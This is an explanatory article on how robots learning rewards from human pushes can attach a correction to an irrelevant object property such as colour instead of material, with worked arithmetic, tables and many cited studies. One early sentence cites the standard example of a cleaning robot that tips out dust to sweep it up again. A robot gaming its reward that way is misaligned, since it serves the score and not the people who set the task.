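# Feature Overspecification in Reward Learning: When a Robot Attaches a Correction to the Wrong Object Property

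## The problem: one correction, several possible reasons

Reward learning is a way to teach a robot to do a task as a particular person wants, without anyone having to write those preferences down in advance. The person demonstrates the task or corrects the robot partway through, and the robot infers a rule for scoring behaviour. It then acts to get the highest score it can. Feature overspecification is a fault in which the score depends on a property of the scene that the person doesn't care about, such as an object's colour. The fault can go unnoticed for a long time because it changes the robot's behaviour only when the irrelevant property or the relevant one appears without the other.

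A robot arm is carrying a red glass cup across a kitchen, 90 cm above a stone floor. The person who lives there knows what happens to glass on stone. She takes hold of the arm and pushes it down by 30 cm, and the cup travels on at 60 cm. At least four rules would explain the push:

- carry glass cups low
- carry red cups low
- carry red glass cups low
- carry all cups low

She meant the rule about glass. The robot has no access to her intention, and all four rules put a red glass cup at 60 cm. They differ only for other cups.

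| Rule | Blue glass cup | Red plastic cup |
|---|---|---|
| Glass cups low | low | high |
| Red cups low | high | low |
| Red glass cups low | high | high |
| All cups low | low | low |

No two rows are the same, so a robot that knew what she wanted for those two cups would know which of the four rules she meant. But she pushed the arm while it held neither cup. There are also more than four possible rules, because these four assume the robot already knows the push was about height. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The same drag moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person might have wanted any of these effects.

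### Why a robot learns a reward at all

A correction is anything a person does, by hand or in words, to change what the robot is doing. Many robots learn nothing from corrections. Under impedance control, which Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) call the most prevalent approach to physical contact in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the arm behaves roughly like a spring anchored to its planned path, so it yields when pushed and returns when released. The person in the kitchen would have to hold the arm down all the way to the cupboard, and do it again tomorrow. Losey and colleagues observe that people often push a robot on purpose because they think it is doing something wrong, such as carrying coffee too far above the table. The push is then evidence about what the person wants, and the robot should keep acting on it after she lets go.

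The robot tries to use this evidence to infer a reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour. An engineer could try to write one by hand, but the result can reward behaviour nobody wanted. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) cites the standard example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for the dust it collects, so its best plan is to tip the dust out and sweep it up again. A single hand-written reward also wouldn't suit everybody, since people differ in what they want and may want something else the next day.

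The robot could also copy the person's movements instead of learning a reward. But copying reproduces her mistakes and tends to fail when the situation changes, whereas a correctly learned reward captures the reason for the movement. A robot whose arm someone has pushed closer to one table can then move closer to a second table without another push. The purpose of learning a reward is to apply corrections to new objects in this way, but a robot that infers the wrong reason will apply that to new objects as well.

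### Features, weights and the odds of a push

A feature is a measurable property that the reward function can take into account. Two will do for the kitchen. Call the height of the cup "glass-height" if the cup is glass (and let the feature be zero for any other cup), and define "red-height" in the same way for red cups. A weight is the number that fixes how much a feature counts in the reward, and in which direction. In much of this research the reward is linear, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still writes it that way:

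R(motion) = Σ (w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …), with the sum running over every step of the motion

A trip's score is the sum, over all its steps, of every feature φ multiplied by its weight w. Suppose the trip across the kitchen has ten steps and glass-height has a weight of −1 per metre. Carrying the red glass cup at 90 cm scores 10 × 0.9 × (−1) = −9, and carrying it at 60 cm scores −6, so lower is better. With a plastic cup, both trips score zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer either.

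To get from a push back to the weights, the robot needs some assumption about how people behave. The usual one is the Boltzmann model. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it in terms of costs; in terms of rewards it is

P(motion) = exp(R(motion)) / Σ exp(R(other motion)), with the sum running over every motion the person could have chosen

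which amounts to saying that people choose better behaviour more often, but not always. If the two trips above were the only options, the difference of 3 points would make the low one e³, or about 20, times as likely as the high one: 95% against 5%. The 5% matters. People are clumsy with robot arms, and a robot that took every push to be perfect might have to rule out the true reward at the first slip. For physical corrections the model also charges the person for effort, so that a hard push which improves nothing comes out as unlikely.

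If the weight of −1 moves from glass-height to red-height, the trips with a red glass cup still score −9 and −6, and the low one is still 95% likely, because the two features have the same value at every step. The formula therefore doesn't favour glass over red. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, call reward learning "fundamentally ill-posed" because many rewards explain the same behaviour. In their simulated test, a robot hands over a coffee mug, and each of five features, such as distance from the laptop, can count in favour, count against or not count. That makes 242 possible preferences (3⁵ minus the case in which nothing matters). The experimenters supplied those features, and a robot that looks for its own has many more to choose from. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, note that when someone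 demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop, the robot can't tell whether the person just likes curved paths.

### How an irrelevant property gets into the reward

Here, a person is indifferent to a property if it has zero weight in their own reward. An overspecified reward depends on such a property anyway.

Overspecification is easy to confuse with underspecification, a term also in use. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, call a feature underspecified when a person's demonstrations give the robot too little guidance about it. They look for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next, since those that people consistently care about vary little. The two faults go together because a robot can learn a reward that depends on colour from evidence that leaves colour open. This variation can't be measured from a single push with a single cup.

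The reward can depend on both the right property and the irrelevant one, here glass and red. It can also depend on the irrelevant property alone, or on a single combined feature, "red and glass", which is zero for any cup that lacks either property. The weights in the table below all explain the push equally well. The other columns show how many points the robot gains by carrying each cup at 60 cm instead of 90 cm.

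| Learned reward | Weights | Red glass | Blue glass | Red plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, as she meant | glass −1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Red added to glass | glass −0.5, red −0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Red in place of glass | red −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Red joined to glass | "red and glass" −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that has learned "red" instead of "glass" gets both of the new cups wrong. A robot that has learned "red and glass" ignores the plastic cup, which seems sensible, but it also leaves the blue glass cup at 90 cm.

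The effect of adding red alongside glass is harder to predict, because the robot weighs the gain from carrying a cup low against everything else in its reward. Suppose that on the next trip the low route is longer, and the extra length subtracts 2 points. The correct reward gives a gain of 3 for carrying the blue glass cup low, which is enough to justify the longer route. The learned reward gives only 1.5, so the robot keeps the cup high. If the extra length subtracts only 1 point, the robot takes the low route for the blue glass cup, but also does so unnecessarily for the red plastic one. The extra property can therefore make the robot too careful with red cups and not careful enough with glass ones, because some of the weight that belonged on glass has gone to red.

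### Missing features and the wrong level of generality

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a method for repairing a robot's set of features from a person's spoken or typed corrections. The paper describes overspecification as one of three ways the set can be wrong. The set may also lack a feature that matters, or contain a feature at the wrong level of generality, covering too few objects or too many. One of the paper's test cases has all three faults. A robot in a simulated kitchen measures its distance to the goal and to the fridge, and a person tells it not to burn itself on the stove. The robot has no feature for the stove, and its feature for the fridge is irrelevant. Adding only the stove would still be too narrow, because the room also has a hot kettle and the person cares about heat.

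A missing feature can cause an overspecified reward. If the robot in the kitchen can measure colour but has no sensor or label for material, it can't learn that the push was about glass and may attribute it to colour instead. Lourenço and colleagues describe a robot that lacks a feature for the distance to objects and so explains a push with the wrong feature. Missing features are hard to prevent because, for most real tasks, nobody can list in advance everything a person might care about.

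The rule "carry all cups low" is too general, because it extends from glass cups to cups of any material. A learned rule can also be too narrow. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, meaning that liquids should stay away from anything water can damage, while the robot learns to avoid laptops. These errors of generality can overlap with overspecification. "Red and glass" includes a property the person doesn't care about, and it also covers too few cups. It still seems worth grouping with the overspecified rewards, because the same irrelevant colour causes the error, but the repair is different. When red is a separate feature, the robot can remove it and keep glass, whereas removing the combined feature "red and glass" removes glass as well.

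Earlier work classified these errors differently. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) distinguishes an aspect of the task that the robot fails to capture from one that it captures poorly. Bobu and colleagues (2023) require a set of features that captures everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and they turn the second requirement into a penalty on the number of dimensions in the robot's description of the task. That penalty applies when "red" is a separate feature alongside "glass". It misses the other two forms, because "red" and "red and glass" each take up one dimension, just as "glass" does. The first requirement, that the robot's features contain what the person attends to, has to rule out those two.

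A robot's good behaviour is weak evidence that it has learned the right features. In another FLEX test, the robot has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop, and a phone lies so close to the laptop that the two overlap. The robot avoids both, which satisfies the simulated user. Removing the laptop reveals that the robot never had a feature for the phone. Similarly, all four rules seem to work perfectly while the red glass cup is the only cup in the house.

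### No property is irrelevant in itself

A robot can't always ignore colour, because sometimes colour alone determines where an object goes. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robots that take instructions in language, reproduces an example from a tidying robot called TidyBot. A yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet, and the language model that directs the robot infers that light clothes belong in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. In another example, from *TidyBot* (2023) itself, a shirt and socks go in the laundry basket while a toy car and a Lego brick go in a storage box, and the shirt's colour makes no difference. Material isn't a more reliable guide. Someone laying a table may want a tumbler to the right of every plate, whether the tumbler is glass or plastic.

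A property's relevance can also change within one room. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) point out in *Context Matters* that the distance between a robot's arm and the stove matters when the stove is hot but not when it is cold. They also had twelve people teach a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on how sharp the utensil was. Six wanted much the same thing, and the other six wanted five different variants of it. The sample is small, but it makes a fixed list of properties that robots may ignore look unpromising.

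*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) treats relevance as something the person has in mind but has not expressed, so the robot has to infer it. The woman in the kitchen was worried that glass would break on stone. If the red cup had been a present from her daughter, she might have pushed the arm down by the same 30 cm to protect only that cup, and a robot that learned to protect all glass would have inferred the wrong reason.

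## How a push becomes weights on colour and material

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) worked out how a robot can learn from a push while it is still carrying out the task. In their opening example, which is much like the kitchen case, a robot carries a mug so high that it would break if it slipped, and a person pushes the arm down. Their method is essentially one line of arithmetic, which for a red glass cup puts as much weight on the colour as on the material.

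### The update rule

The robot begins with a planned motion, the one that scores highest under its current weights. The push acts on the arm for only a moment, so the robot has to work out what whole motion the person would have preferred. It does this by bending the plan. As Losey and colleagues describe it, the start and the end stay fixed, the point she pushed moves to its new position, and the points on either side follow smoothly. The result is the corrected motion. The robot then adds up each feature along both motions and changes its weights:

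new weights = old weights + α × (feature totals of the corrected motion − feature totals of the planned motion)

The positive step size α sets how much one push changes the weights. A feature's weight goes up if the feature is higher on the corrected motion than on the planned one, and down if it is lower. The robot then replans with the new weights, so the push affects the rest of the trip.

The rule follows from the Boltzmann model and one extra assumption. Under the model (after an approximation that spares the robot from summing over every other possible motion), a set of weights is more plausible the more points it gives the corrected motion over the planned one. That alone would favour ever larger weights. So the robot also assumes that the true weights probably lie near its existing guess, and it subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the change. Write w for the weights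 and ΔΦ for the difference in feature totals. The robot looks for the w that maximises

w · ΔΦ − |w − old weights|² / 2α

where w · ΔΦ means multiplying each weight by the difference in its feature and adding up the results. The update rule is the exact solution.

In the kitchen example, the robot has three features: the cup's height regardless of material, and glass-height and red-height as before. All three weights start at zero, and α is 1. Each total is averaged over the trip's ten steps to keep the numbers small, and the push lowers the whole trip by 0.3 m. The totals are (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) for the planned motion and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) for the corrected one. The difference, (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3), gives the new weights. Glass-height gets only a third of the total weight, even though she pushed because the cup was glass.

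The equal split comes from the squared penalty, and nothing in the push supports it. A weight of −0.9 on glass alone would explain the push equally well. But the square of one change of 0.9 is 0.81, while the squares of three changes of 0.3 add up to 0.27, so the robot spreads the change over every feature that moved.

Losey and colleagues tested the rule with ten people, who corrected a robot arm that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high above a table, or over a laptop. When the robot used the rule, people pushed with less force and for less time than they did under impedance control, and they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7 instead of 1.7. These results are good evidence that robots can learn from pushes, but little evidence about whether the weight ends up on the right feature, because the robot had only two features in each task, which were the length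 of the path and the one the experimenters wanted people to correct. Bajcsy and colleagues state that they take the relevant features as given.

### Four cups, four corrections

She then corrects the robot on three more cups, moving each by 0.3 m. She pushes a blue glass cup down, then lifts a red plastic cup and a blue plastic cup, both of which the robot is carrying low for no reason. The weights in each row of the table are the weights from the row above plus the values in the middle column.

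| Correction | Change in (height, glass-height, red-height) | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the red glass cup | (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3) | (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3) |
| Lowers a blue glass cup | (−0.3, −0.3, 0) | (−0.6, −0.6, −0.3) |
| Raises a red plastic cup | (+0.3, 0, +0.3) | (−0.3, −0.6, 0) |
| Raises a blue plastic cup | (+0.3, 0, 0) | (0, −0.6, 0) |

After the fourth correction, only glass has a weight. Before then, the robot misjudges several cups. The next table shows the points it gains by carrying each cup at 60 cm instead of 90 cm. This gain is −0.3 times the sum of the weights that apply to the cup.

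| After correcting | Red glass | Blue glass | Red plastic | Blue plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red glass | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Blue glass | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Red plastic | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Blue plastic | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

After the first push, the robot protects blue glass too little. Blue glass is as fragile as red glass, but the robot earns only two-thirds as many points for a low trip with it. The robot also protects red plastic too much, since a low trip with red plastic should earn no points.

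The second push makes the robot handle plastic cups worse. It leaves the weight on red unchanged, because no red cup is involved, but adds to the weight on height, which applies to every cup. Suppose the low route is longer and carries a penalty of 0.2 points. After the first push, the penalty for carrying the red plastic cup high is 0.18, so the robot carries it high. After the second, that penalty is 0.27, so the robot carries it low. The woman has corrected how the robot carries a blue glass cup, and sees it change how it carries a red plastic one. Only the third correction takes the weight off red, which it can do because that cup is red but not glass.

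With the same penalty of 0.2 points, the robot carries all four cups as she wants after the third correction, so she has no reason to make a fourth. The leftover weight of −0.3 on height would affect the robot's behaviour only on a route where the penalty for going low is less than 0.09 points. If she made the fourth correction on such a route, the weights would be in the right proportion, but the gain for glass would fall to 0.18 and the robot would go back to carrying glass cups high in the kitchen until she pushed again. The rule adjusts the strength of the weights and their proportions at the same time, so a correction that improves the proportions can weaken a preference that was already working.

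### What a set of corrections can identify

A correction provides information about the weights only through w · ΔΦ, the corrected motion's score minus the planned motion's score. For the red glass cup, this difference is −0.3 times the sum of the three weights, so (−0.9, 0, 0), (0, −0.9, 0), (0, 0, −0.9) and (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3) all explain the push equally well. Features that always change together in the data are confounded, and if they change by equal amounts, the data determine only the sum of their weights.

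In general, a robot can recover every weight only if it has seen as many independent differences ΔΦ as it has features. Differences are independent if none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. A hundred pushes on red glass cups supply only one independent difference, because each push produces a multiple of (1, 1, 1).

Three cups are enough to determine the three weights in the kitchen example. Suppose the robot could learn from her corrections exactly how much height matters to her for each cup, and the values were −0.6 for red glass, −0.6 for blue glass and 0 for red plastic. The two glass cups have the same value and differ only in colour, so the weight on red is zero. The value for red plastic is 0, so the weight on height is zero too, which leaves −0.6 for glass. The update rule also needed the blue plastic cup because the rule takes a step after each correction instead of solving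 for all the weights at once.

The same count works for more properties. If an object has k yes-or-no properties whose effects add together, there are k + 1 unknown weights, one for each property and one for height itself. In principle, k + 1 suitably chosen objects are enough to find them, such as one plain object and k others with a single property each. But the effects may not add together. A person might care only about cups that are both red and glass, which no combination of separate weights can express. If the properties can interact in any way, each of the 2^k combinations needs its own number, so ten properties require 1,024 objects instead of 11. If only pairs of properties can interact, ten properties require 56 objects, which is still far more than most people would correct.

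Even the 11 is optimistic, because a push doesn't give the robot exact values for the weights. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) makes the weaker assumption that the corrected motion is better than the planned one. Under that assumption, lowering the red glass cup shows only that the three weights add up to less than zero. Determining their sizes takes several corrections per object. With fewer objects than the count requires, the robot needs some other basis for choosing between broader and narrower rules.

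### Whether more corrections would help

Whether more data fixes this depends on which data the robot gathers. Ten pushes on the red glass cup would leave the weights at (−3, −3, −3), in the same proportion as after the first push, and the robot would be ten times as protective of red plastic. The person is also unlikely to make all ten pushes, because the robot already carries that cup low after one.

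Ngui and colleagues tested whether a simulated robot could learn to avoid a laptop that had an irrelevant cup beside it. The robot learned from feature traces, movements in which someone guides the arm from where a feature is strong to where it is weak. Every trace away from the laptop also led away from the cup and from that part of the table. The researchers compared four kinds of model on growing numbers of traces, with five runs for each number. When only the robot moved in the traces, none of the models tied the feature to the laptop itself. They learned to avoid the place where the laptop and cup had originally stood. In a simpler scene without the cup, all four models learned the feature from the same kind of trace, though one needed more traces than the others. More traces therefore helped only when the scene was unambiguous. Moving the laptop while keeping the robot's motion the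 same did help in the ambiguous scene, but only one model then came close to the right answer. The researchers made the traces themselves, so the experiment shows what such data can teach a model, but not what data ordinary people would provide.

The best argument for waiting is that a real household is less uniform than this, so a blue glass cup will turn up sooner or later. But objects often come in sets. Suppose the house has ten glass cups, nine of them red, and she pushes each one down once. The update rule ends at (−3, −3, −2.7), so the weight on red is still 90% as large as the weight on glass. A method that solved for all the weights together could make better use of the one blue cup, but it would rely on a single push, and people's pushes are noisy.

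She also has to notice the mistake and care enough to correct it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists assumptions behind earlier work, including that people correct a robot only when its objective differs significantly from theirs, and that they can tell accurately when a correction is necessary. If the first assumption holds, people will correct a large error, such as carrying a glass cup too high above stone, but not a small one, such as carrying a red plastic cup 30 cm lower than necessary. The robot will then see many glass cups lowered and few red plastic cups raised, although raising the red plastic cup is the correction that would remove colour from the reward.

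The robot may also be able to learn from the times when she does nothing. If it carries a red plastic cup high above the stone and she doesn't intervene, that is some evidence that red doesn't matter. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, cite earlier work that uses such non-interventions and study the moments before a person intervenes, using 876 corrections from 120 people. One version of their method assumes that the person sees the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until the intervention, and another assumes that the person sees it as improving up to some point and then getting worse. The robot can use either assumption to derive comparisons between earlier and later moments, in addition to the usual comparison between the corrected motion and the planned one. The comparisons from before the intervention were good for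 predicting when people would correct the robot, those from after it were particularly good for inferring the goal, and the two together did well at both.

This kind of timing could settle some ambiguities in the kitchen. If the woman waits to push until the cup leaves the rug and passes over bare stone, she is probably responding at least partly to the floor. Timing can't show whether she is responding to glass or to red, because the cup is both throughout the trip. Her response to a red plastic cup is informative, whether she raises it or lets it pass, because that cup is red but not glass. Letting it pass is weaker evidence, though, since she may have been looking elsewhere.

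### Updating one feature at a time

People's pushes often change more than they intend. Someone who presses a robot's arm towards the table may also tilt the cup, and the update rule then teaches the robot to prefer tilted cups. *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, a follow-up paper from the group that developed the rule, has the robot assume that the person is trying to change only one feature at any moment, work out which one, and update only that weight. The paper's abstract appears in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

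In the method Losey and colleagues describe, the robot would ideally calculate how changing each feature's weight would shift its planned motion, then pick the feature whose shift best matches the push. That takes too long while someone is pushing, so the robot instead picks the feature that changed most, after scaling all of them to be equally sensitive.

In one simulation, a simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table but kept accidentally pulling it towards her body. With the original rule, she had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average, partly to undo what it had learned about her body. When the robot learned about one feature at a time, the average fell to 3.56. The two methods performed identically when she made no accidental movements.

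The user study gave a more mixed result. Twelve people taught a robot arm to carry a cup, once when only the robot's weight for height above the table was wrong, and once when its weight for the cup's angle was wrong too. When both were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the learned weights clearly closer to the right ones. When only height was wrong, the overall match was about the same as with the original rule. The robot kept the cup's angle closer to the ideal but ended up further from the right height. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo things, but they didn't spend less time or use less force correcting it. Unlike the woman in the kitchen, the participants knew which features the robot had and which way of learning it was using.

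In her case the method can't single out a feature, because height, glass-height and red-height all change by 0.3. The slower calculation also ties, because changing any of the three weights shifts the robot's plan in the same way while it is holding a red glass cup. If an arbitrary tie-break picks glass, the robot is right by luck. If it picks red, the weights become (0, 0, −0.3) and the blue glass cup gets no protection, which is worse than the equal split. Small errors in perception could also determine which feature is chosen. Suppose the camera system gives a probability of 100% that the cup is red but only 90% that it is glass, and the robot scales glass-height accordingly. Glass-height then changes by 0.27, less than the other two features, so the method never picks glass.

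The method fails here even though it correctly assumes that the woman wanted to change just one feature. It was built for people who can't push accurately, and it relies on the accidental changes being smaller than the intended one. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues) uses the term "feature coupling" for a push that alters other features along with the intended one, as when a driver who wants to slow a car also moves it sideways. Someone with a steadier hand could avoid that sort of coupling, but the colour and material of a red glass cup move together, however skilled the person pushing it is.

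### Keeping track of what is uncertain

The original rule gives the robot a single set of weights and no measure of how certain each one is. In Losey and O'Malley's example, a person pushes a robot away from a laptop near a table, and the robot learns to avoid both, though the person may not mind it crossing the table. They therefore track a range of plausible weights as well as a best guess, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The weights are the hidden quantity, and the feature totals of each corrected motion are the measurements. The update looks like the original one, except that a matrix calculated from the current uncertainty replaces the step size α, and each correction also updates the uncertainty. After the push, the robot is confident that it should avoid the laptop but remains unsure whether it should avoid the table.

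In the cup example, suppose the robot begins equally unsure about all three weights, with a variance of 1 for each, and that corrections with a given cup eventually reveal the exact sum of the weights that apply to it. Initially, the variance of the sum of all three weights is 3, and the variance of the difference between the glass and red weights is 2. Pushes on red glass cups reduce the variance of the sum to 0 but leave the variance of the difference at 2, however many pushes she makes. Corrections with a blue glass cup then reduce the variance of the difference to 0.5, and corrections with a red plastic cup bring it to 0.

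This kind of robot can tell that it doesn't know whether she meant glass or red, which is an advance on the original rule. It can use that uncertainty to decide what to do next. Losey and O'Malley let the robot choose the scene for the next correction, for instance by varying where the laptop stands or where the arm starts. Before it knows what the correction will be, the robot can calculate how much uncertainty each scene would remove. In the kitchen it would choose to carry a blue glass cup or a red plastic one. Carrying a blue glass cup high over stone as a test could break it, but Losey and O'Malley also consider virtual scenes, which avoid that risk. If no further corrections are available, the robot can avoid whatever it is unsure about. Here it would carry every cup low if it is either glass or red, which would make trips with red plastic cups longer.

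Starting with unequal variances is another way to favour glass. Abi Nader and colleagues write the update with a matrix of prior variances in place of α, so the weight on a feature changes less if the robot expects that feature to matter less. If height and glass start with a variance of 1 and red with 0.1, the first push gives weights of (−0.3, −0.3, −0.03). The weight on red is so small only because the robot assumed that people rarely care about colour. In a house where the red cups are the heirlooms, the same assumption would make the robot slow to learn that colour matters. Abi Nader and colleagues adjust the variances according to what the person says while pushing, so they at least depend on that person and that push.

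### Pushes that no known feature explains

All of these calculations assume that glass is on the robot's list of features. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains why tracking uncertainty doesn't protect the robot when glass is missing from the list. The robot estimates which of its candidate rewards is correct without checking whether any of them is, so it can become very confident in the best candidate even when all of them are wrong.

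The paper proposes that the robot estimate how well its known features can explain what the person did, and learn less when the explanation is poor. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a push looks irrelevant to the robot if it isn't the best way to achieve any objective the robot knows about. One can build this into the Boltzmann model by multiplying all the rewards by a confidence factor. At a factor of 1 the model works as before, and at 0 every motion is equally likely whatever the weights are, so the robot learns nothing from the push. In the 2018 paper's user study with a robot arm, this more cautious method reduced unintended learning.

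The check guards against a robot attributing a push to a feature it has because it lacks the right one. Lourenço and colleagues, who build on the check, add that a robot can make the same error even when it has the right feature, if it learned that feature in scenes too unlike the present one. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, expect every robot to encounter features that nobody programmed in, and they replace the fixed list of features with a neural network that learns the reward from scratch.

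Whether the check catches the error depends on which other features the robot has. Suppose its only features are speed and distance from the wall. The woman's downward push on the cup changes neither, so the robot can detect that the push was about a feature it lacks. Now suppose the robot has features for height and red-height but none for glass. A straight push downwards is the most direct way to reduce red-height, so confidence is high and the robot updates both weights to −0.3. The check doesn't flag the push, because it only flags pushes that none of the robot's features can explain, and colour explains this one completely. The check also misses the error when the robot has all three features, because it can't distinguish the correct explanation from the wrong one.

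If glass is missing from the list, a contradiction does appear over several corrections. She pushes a red glass cup down, and both weights go to −0.3. She lifts a red plastic cup, and both return to zero. The next time the robot carries the red glass cup, it is back at 90 cm, and she has to push it down again. The listed features can account for each correction on its own, so a check that looked at one correction at a time would pass them all while the weights went back and forth. To detect that a feature is missing, the robot would have to compare the corrections and find that she had treated two red cups in opposite ways.

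## Too narrow or too broad: how the robot settles on a rule

The weight update changes several weights at once after a push. A robot can instead give each of the four kitchen rules its own probability. It starts with a prior, which is how strongly it believes in each rule before the push. It multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability of what it observed if the woman has that rule in mind, and then scales the results to add up to 100%. This is Bayesian inference, and the likelihood is the difficult part. All four rules predict that she will push a red glass cup down, but they may differ in how well they explain why the cup was a red glass one.

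### The size principle

A child learning words has the same difficulty. Someone points to a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word might mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals, and more Dalmatians don't rule out any of these. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, suppose that the speaker picks examples at random from everything the word covers. If it covers K things, each has a 1/K chance of being the example, and the likelihood of n examples is (1/K)ⁿ. The examples are therefore more likely under a narrow meaning that fits them than under a broad one, and this advantage multiplies with every example, which they call the size principle. If "fep" meant dogs, four examples picked at random would be unlikely to all be Dalmatians.

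Suppose the house has 40 cups: 4 red glass, 12 blue glass, 8 red plastic and 16 blue plastic. The robot starts with 25% on each rule, and the woman pushes down three red glass cups, one after another. If the robot applies the size principle, its beliefs change like this:

| Rule | Cups covered | After one cup | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red glass cups low | 4 | 59% | 84% | 95% |
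| Red cups low | 12 | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| Glass cups low | 16 | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| All cups low | 40 | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |

After one cup the likelihoods are 1/4, 1/12, 1/16 and 1/40. They add up to 0.421, and 1/4 is 59% of that.

The robot's belief in "glass" has dropped from 25% to about 1%, even though she meant glass and nothing she did contradicted it. To decide about a new cup, the robot adds up the probabilities of the rules that cover it. "Glass" and "all" both cover a blue glass cup, so the probability that it needs care is 21% after the first push and 1.6% after the third.

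A prior in favour of "glass" delays the shift to "red glass" but doesn't prevent it. Each red glass cup multiplies the odds of "red glass" against "glass" by 4, because "red glass" covers 4 cups and "glass" covers 16. A robot that starts out ten times as confident in "glass" will prefer "red glass" after two cups. The factor depends on what is in the cupboard. If nine of ten glass cups are red, it is only 10/9, and three examples hardly change the odds.

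The robot still needs a prior. Forty cups form about a trillion sets, and Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who gave every possible set the same prior would always favour the one that contains exactly the examples seen so far, so it would never generalise. If just one such rule, "carry this particular cup low", is added to the kitchen example, it gets 70% of the probability after the first push because it covers only one cup. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which rules are worth considering, and the robot then uses the size principle to choose among them.

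### Chosen and chance examples

The 95% also depends on the assumption that she picked the cups because of her rule. Suppose instead that the robot was clearing a shelf and took whatever cup came next. Each cup then has a 1 in 40 chance of being in its gripper, whichever rule she has in mind. The likelihoods are equal, so every rule stays at 25% after one push or three. If the robot wrongly assumes she chose those cups, it will overspecify with growing confidence.

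Most corrections look like chance examples. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a person starting to guide the arm when she sees the robot making a mistake. The robot has already picked up the cup, so she decides only whether to step in. The cup is also fixed in the Boltzmann model, which sums over the motions she could have chosen for that cup but not over other cups she could have chosen.

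If she instead chooses a cup from the cupboard to demonstrate her rule, her choice carries information, and a robot that ignores it will learn too little. Suppose she shows the robot a red glass cup and a blue glass cup, and carries both low. Only the rules "glass" and "all" cover both cups. Under the size principle, "glass" has a probability of 86%, because if her rule covered all 40 cups, it would be a coincidence that both her examples were glass. Under the chance assumption, the two rules stay equally likely however many glass cups she shows, so the robot would need other evidence to learn whether her rule covers plastic cups.

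A helpful teacher does more than pick a random member of the rule. *Sampling assumptions*, a textbook chapter, gives a formula for this that goes back to work by Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths:

P(teacher shows this example | rule) ∝ P(learner believes the rule | this example)^α

The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right rule, and α sets how strongly. Suppose α = 1, the teacher can choose among the four kinds of cup, and the learner starts by treating every rule that fits as equally likely. The learner would give "glass" a probability of 1/4 after seeing a red glass cup, which fits all four rules, and 1/2 after seeing a blue glass cup, which fits two. A teacher who means "glass" will therefore show the blue glass cup two times out of three, while one who means "red glass" has to show a red glass cup every time. If the robot sees a red glass cup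 and infers the rule from how such a teacher chooses examples, it gives "red glass" a probability of 56%, "red" and "glass" 19% each, and "all" 6%.

That is close to the result the size principle gives, although it doesn't depend on the number of cups in the house. The reasoning is sound if she chose the cup carefully, but if she just took the nearest one, she has accidentally misled the robot.

Many real cases will fall in between. For example, someone who has just corrected the arm may hand it another cup to see whether it has understood. Even a small chance that she chose the cups deliberately greatly changes the calculation. If the robot assumes a 10% probability that she picked each cup deliberately, and that the cup was otherwise random, three red glass cups still raise the probability of "red glass" to 61% and lower that of "glass" to 14%, so a small mistake about where the examples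 came from is enough to produce the wrong rule.

### How people generalise from a few examples

People narrow their guesses roughly as the size principle predicts. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 adults pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles and taught them made-up words. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, participants extended the word to 76% of the objects in the same everyday category, such as other breeds of dog. They extended it to 16% after three Dalmatians and 91% after three different breeds. Because participants extended the word so widely after one example, people seem to start with a prior in favour of everyday categories, which the robot with four equal priors lacks.

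In their experiments, four-year-olds narrowed a word's meaning when they heard it for three similar objects, but not when they heard it three times for the same object. Three pushes on one cup should likewise count as one example of which cups she cares about, even if they give the robot a better estimate of how low she wants that cup.

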